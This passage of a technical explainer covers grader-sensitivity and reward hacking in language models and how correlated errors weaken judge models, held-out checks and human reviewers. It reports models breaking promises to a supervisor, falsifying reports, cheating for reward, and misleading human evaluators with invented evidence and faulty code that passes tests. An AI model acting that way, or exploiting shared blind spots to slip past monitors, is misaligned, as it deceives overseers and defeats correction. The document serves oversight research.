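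The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at any cost. If each copy then follows the grader described in its documents, the model is sensitive to what the grader rewards. The documents include the leaders' preferences because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that users and developers want the same thing.

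They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Grader described in the documents | Early version | Late version |
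|---|---|---|
| Rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a much larger difference late in training. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. Training had made the model's honesty depend more on the grader, which helps if the grader really rewards honesty but is harmful otherwise.

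Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, company leaders and an invented European law. Its choices changed little when those other authorities conflicted with each other, so the late version had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. But the increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

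The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to favor a known authority. It usually identified the right one, but a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. On short programming problems, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

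## How independent the checking judges must be

A held-out judge is useful only if it catches what the frozen judge misses. Two judges are independent on bad optimized outputs if one judge missing an output doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. Accuracy on ordinary data can't measure this, because it doesn't show whether the judges make errors on the same outputs, and because optimization may produce outputs that were rare in that data.

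### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad outputs (10% of 10%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same outputs, 10% get past both, and the second judge catches nothing that the first missed. Each judge's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the judges' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

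p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss rates are 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Bad outputs both judges miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If both judges have the same miss rate p, the last column equals p + ρ(1 − p). Improving the judges' accuracy therefore helps less than one might expect. For example, two judges that each miss 1% of bad outputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, still share about half their misses.

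A lower correlation between two judges' misses doesn't guarantee fewer shared misses either, because a more unusual judge may also be less accurate. If two judges each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of cases get past both. Replacing the second judge with one that misses 20% raises this share to 5.1%, even if the correlation falls to 0.26.

### Why optimization makes these figures optimistic

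At a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through 5.5% of ordinary bad outputs. Optimizing against the first judge shifts the policy toward outputs that this judge passes. If the only bad outputs left are ones the first judge misses, and they are typical of its misses, the second judge misses 55% of them. If the developer then discards everything the second judge flags, the remaining bad outputs are all ones that both judges miss.

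The remaining outputs may also be far from typical. Suppose one bad output in 1,000 uses a trick that fools both judges, and each judge independently misses 10% of the rest. The correlation between their errors, measured on ordinary outputs, is then only about 0.01. If training rewards the trick until 90% of bad outputs use it, both judges will miss at least 90% of the bad outputs.

Optimization can also reveal differences between judges that don't show up on ordinary data. Pathak and Dufour's MobileNetV2 detectors all had the same task and design, but some caught nearly every picture from generators that had learned to fool other detectors. A developer therefore has to measure how much the judges' errors overlap on optimized outputs.

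### What judges can share

Earlier cases suggest several sources of shared errors:

- **Data and labels:** reward models trained on the same human preferences all came to favor long summaries and lists.
- **Pretraining:** reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy overrated more of the same answers.
- **Architecture:** pictures that fooled one ResNet-50 detector usually fooled another, while an Inception-v3 detector caught about half.
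- **Input format:** language-model judges read their instructions and the answer as text, so an invented rule in the answer can mislead many of them.
- **Copied reasoning:** a policy trained against a judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning fooled both.

Changing the type of judge may not be enough to make the check independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge, made mistakes in the same places as language models.

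### How much language models' errors overlap

Several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap, though on ordinary questions and answers, not on outputs optimized against one of the judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

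Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. It builds on an earlier one:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two judges each miss 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree in 91% of cases, while independent judges would agree in 82%. Their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The new measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

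Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this trend.

They also had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

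The strongest judges can share most of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula above, when one judge is wrong, a second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time.

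Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the same as for

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking them to reason in writing first raised the correlation to 0.46.

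Weaker judges can add more independent evidence than another strong one. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A weak judge may be more useful for flagging outputs to investigate than for casting an equal vote.

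Choosing judges from different model families also has a limited effect on the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models assess true and false claims, and used linear probes to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Pairs of probes accepted the same false claims less often than pairs of written verdicts did, but only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated.

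### Why pairs of judges don't describe a panel

Even knowing how every pair of judges behaves doesn't reveal how often the whole panel fails. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of bad output, and three judges miss them in one of two patterns:

| Kind of bad output | Judges that miss it, first pattern | Judges that miss it, second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 only |
| B | 1 and 3 | 2 only |
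| C | 2 and 3 | 3 only |
| D | None | 1, 2 and 3 |

In both patterns, each judge misses half the outputs, and any two judges both miss a quarter of them, as independent judges would. But the full panel misses none of the outputs in the first pattern and a quarter of them in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 failures, the true rate is uncertain, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. Question format also mattered. When models had to write out answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, they all failed on 12.7%.

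### Finding some shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give two judges a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so if both judges accept both claims, they must share an error.

Suppose the judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The test proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, but misses the four cases where at least one judge accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Training a judge to be consistent can make the test less useful, because it removes contradictions but may leave the errors.

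### How a held-out judge wears out

A held-out judge loses some of its independence when developers use its scores to make decisions. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, but the judge's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Choosing the version with the highest score is best-of-20 sampling over models instead of answers, and that score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

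Statisticians know the same problem from holdout sets, which are data kept out of training to test the result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it in *The reusable holdout* with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The researchers selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63% because they had used that set to choose the attributes.

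Less obvious decisions, such as tuning a model's settings or deciding when to stop training, have the same effect, according to Dwork, Feldman and colleagues in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. Hardt (2015), a coauthor of that paper, points to machine-learning competitions, where teams adjust their models after seeing their scores on a public leaderboard. Those scores can keep improving while the models' real accuracy does not.

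Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst can learn from the holdout set:

1. The program calculates a result, such as a classifier's accuracy, on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it reports only the training value.
3. Otherwise, it reports the holdout value with a little random noise added.

Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, which ensures that changing one example hardly affects the probability of any reported result. The analyst therefore learns about general patterns but very little about individual examples. Thresholdout can check an enormous number of results, but the number of overfitted results it can detect grows only roughly as the square of the holdout set's size.

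This protects a set of test prompts, but not the judge that grades the answers. A developer who has chosen versions by a held-out judge's score therefore needs another check that played no part in the choice. In their work on research plans, Goel, Hazra and colleagues selected a version using two automatic judges, then had human experts rate it.

### Holdout best-of-n sampling

A judge can also give the same answer different scores if it grades it twice. Best-of-n sampling favors answers whose scores are high by chance, so the winning score overstates what the judge would give the answer on average. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) corrects this by using some scores to select an answer and others to evaluate it.

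Suppose a judge grades answers A and B in three rounds. A scores 9, 4 and 5, and B scores 5, 7 and 3. A averages 6 and B averages 5, so the usual method chooses A and reports 6. The holdout method uses two rounds to choose and the third round to evaluate, then rotates the rounds.

| Rounds used to choose | A's average | B's average | Winner | Winner's score in the remaining round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
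| 1 and 2 | 6.5 | 6.0 | A | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | B | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 7.0 | 4.0 | A | 4 |

The estimate is the average of the last column, 4.67. Any single estimate may be too high or too low, but the errors average to zero if the scores are independent and the judge doesn't change over time.

This estimates the result of choosing with two scores per answer, not all three. Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the scores, no method can use K existing scores per answer to give an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses K or more.

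Removing the bias also makes the estimate less precise. For two equally good answers with normally distributed scores, the holdout method's mean squared error is about three times that of the usual method at K = 100, and more than 20 times at K = 10,000. The developer can instead choose with all the existing scores and then have the judge grade the winner once more. This takes only one more call to the judge, or 65 instead of 64 for 16 answers with four scores each. One new score is noisy, so the developer still has to average over many prompts.

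If the judge's repeated scores share errors, the bias returns. In simulations where each score's noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, the holdout estimate was 0.04 too high when the noise in repeated scores had a correlation of 0.1, and 0.24 too high when the correlation was 0.8. Shah and Li used only simulated scores, so it remains unclear how well real judges meet the assumption of independent noise. Even when the noise is independent, the method estimates the judge's average score, so if the judge gives every list two extra points, the estimate includes them.

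### When people are the judges

People may not share a language model's errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models were worth, although the majority view of human raters also defined the correct answers.

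Reward models learn from human preferences, so an answer that exploits a reward model may exploit the same weakness in people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using questions about long stories and programming problems. They trained policies against a reward model for the story questions, while the reward for the programming problems depended on passing two simple tests that imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

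The researchers hired 35 people to judge answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. Training hardly improved correctness, but people approved more of the answers. With one reward model, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers about stories after training, up from 41.0% before. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

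Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, and their findings greatly weaken this as evidence about ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the program had cut the stories so short that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. The policy could still learn to sound convincing, even though it could rarely learn the correct answer.

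Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign of reward exploitation. In another run, they kept the newer model and written reasoning but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories made a large difference, but reward exploitation still did not return. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

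The original study still shows that people with little time can accept convincing wrong answers. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The study doesn't show how often normal training produces such answers.

Help from an AI can make human checks less independent too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people who see the output of an AI they know is usually but not always right, and finds that giving them useful assistance is difficult. Human checkers should therefore record their own verdict before seeing the frozen judge's.

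### Choosing a checker

| Checker | What it may share with the frozen judge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Training data, labels, pretraining, input format | One more model call per output |
| Fresh judge | Architecture, labeling mistakes | New labels and training after each optimization |
| People | Preferences that trained the judge, such as a liking for confident answers | Time and pay |
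| Mechanical test | Gaps in what the test covers, if the judge learned from it | Writing a thorough test; running it is usually cheap |

Human checking is expensive even for short tasks. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct verdict on a story question and up to $9 for a program, and their study took 150 hours of human work. Mechanical grading is much cheaper. Chen's main comparison of 67 models cost about $111, including the models' answers. But mechanical tests need good coverage. The programming problems in Wen's study came with an average of 34 tests each, while the human evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple ones per program.

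The independence needed depends on how many bad outputs the frozen judge passes. Suppose 30% of the outputs it passes are bad, and the second judge passes all the good ones. If the second judge misses 10% of the bad ones, about 4% of the outputs that pass both are still bad. If it misses 55%, 19% are. To get below 1%, the second judge must miss no more than about 2.4% of the bad outputs the frozen judge passed.

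Showing that a judge meets this standard takes many reliable labels. Even if the judge catches every bad output in the test, the test must include about 126 of them to give 95% confidence that the judge's miss rate is below 2.4%. If 30% of the passed outputs are bad, people or a mechanical test would have to check about 420 to find that many. A much stronger round of optimization would require a new sample, because the policy may then produce different kinds of bad outputs that the judge misses.
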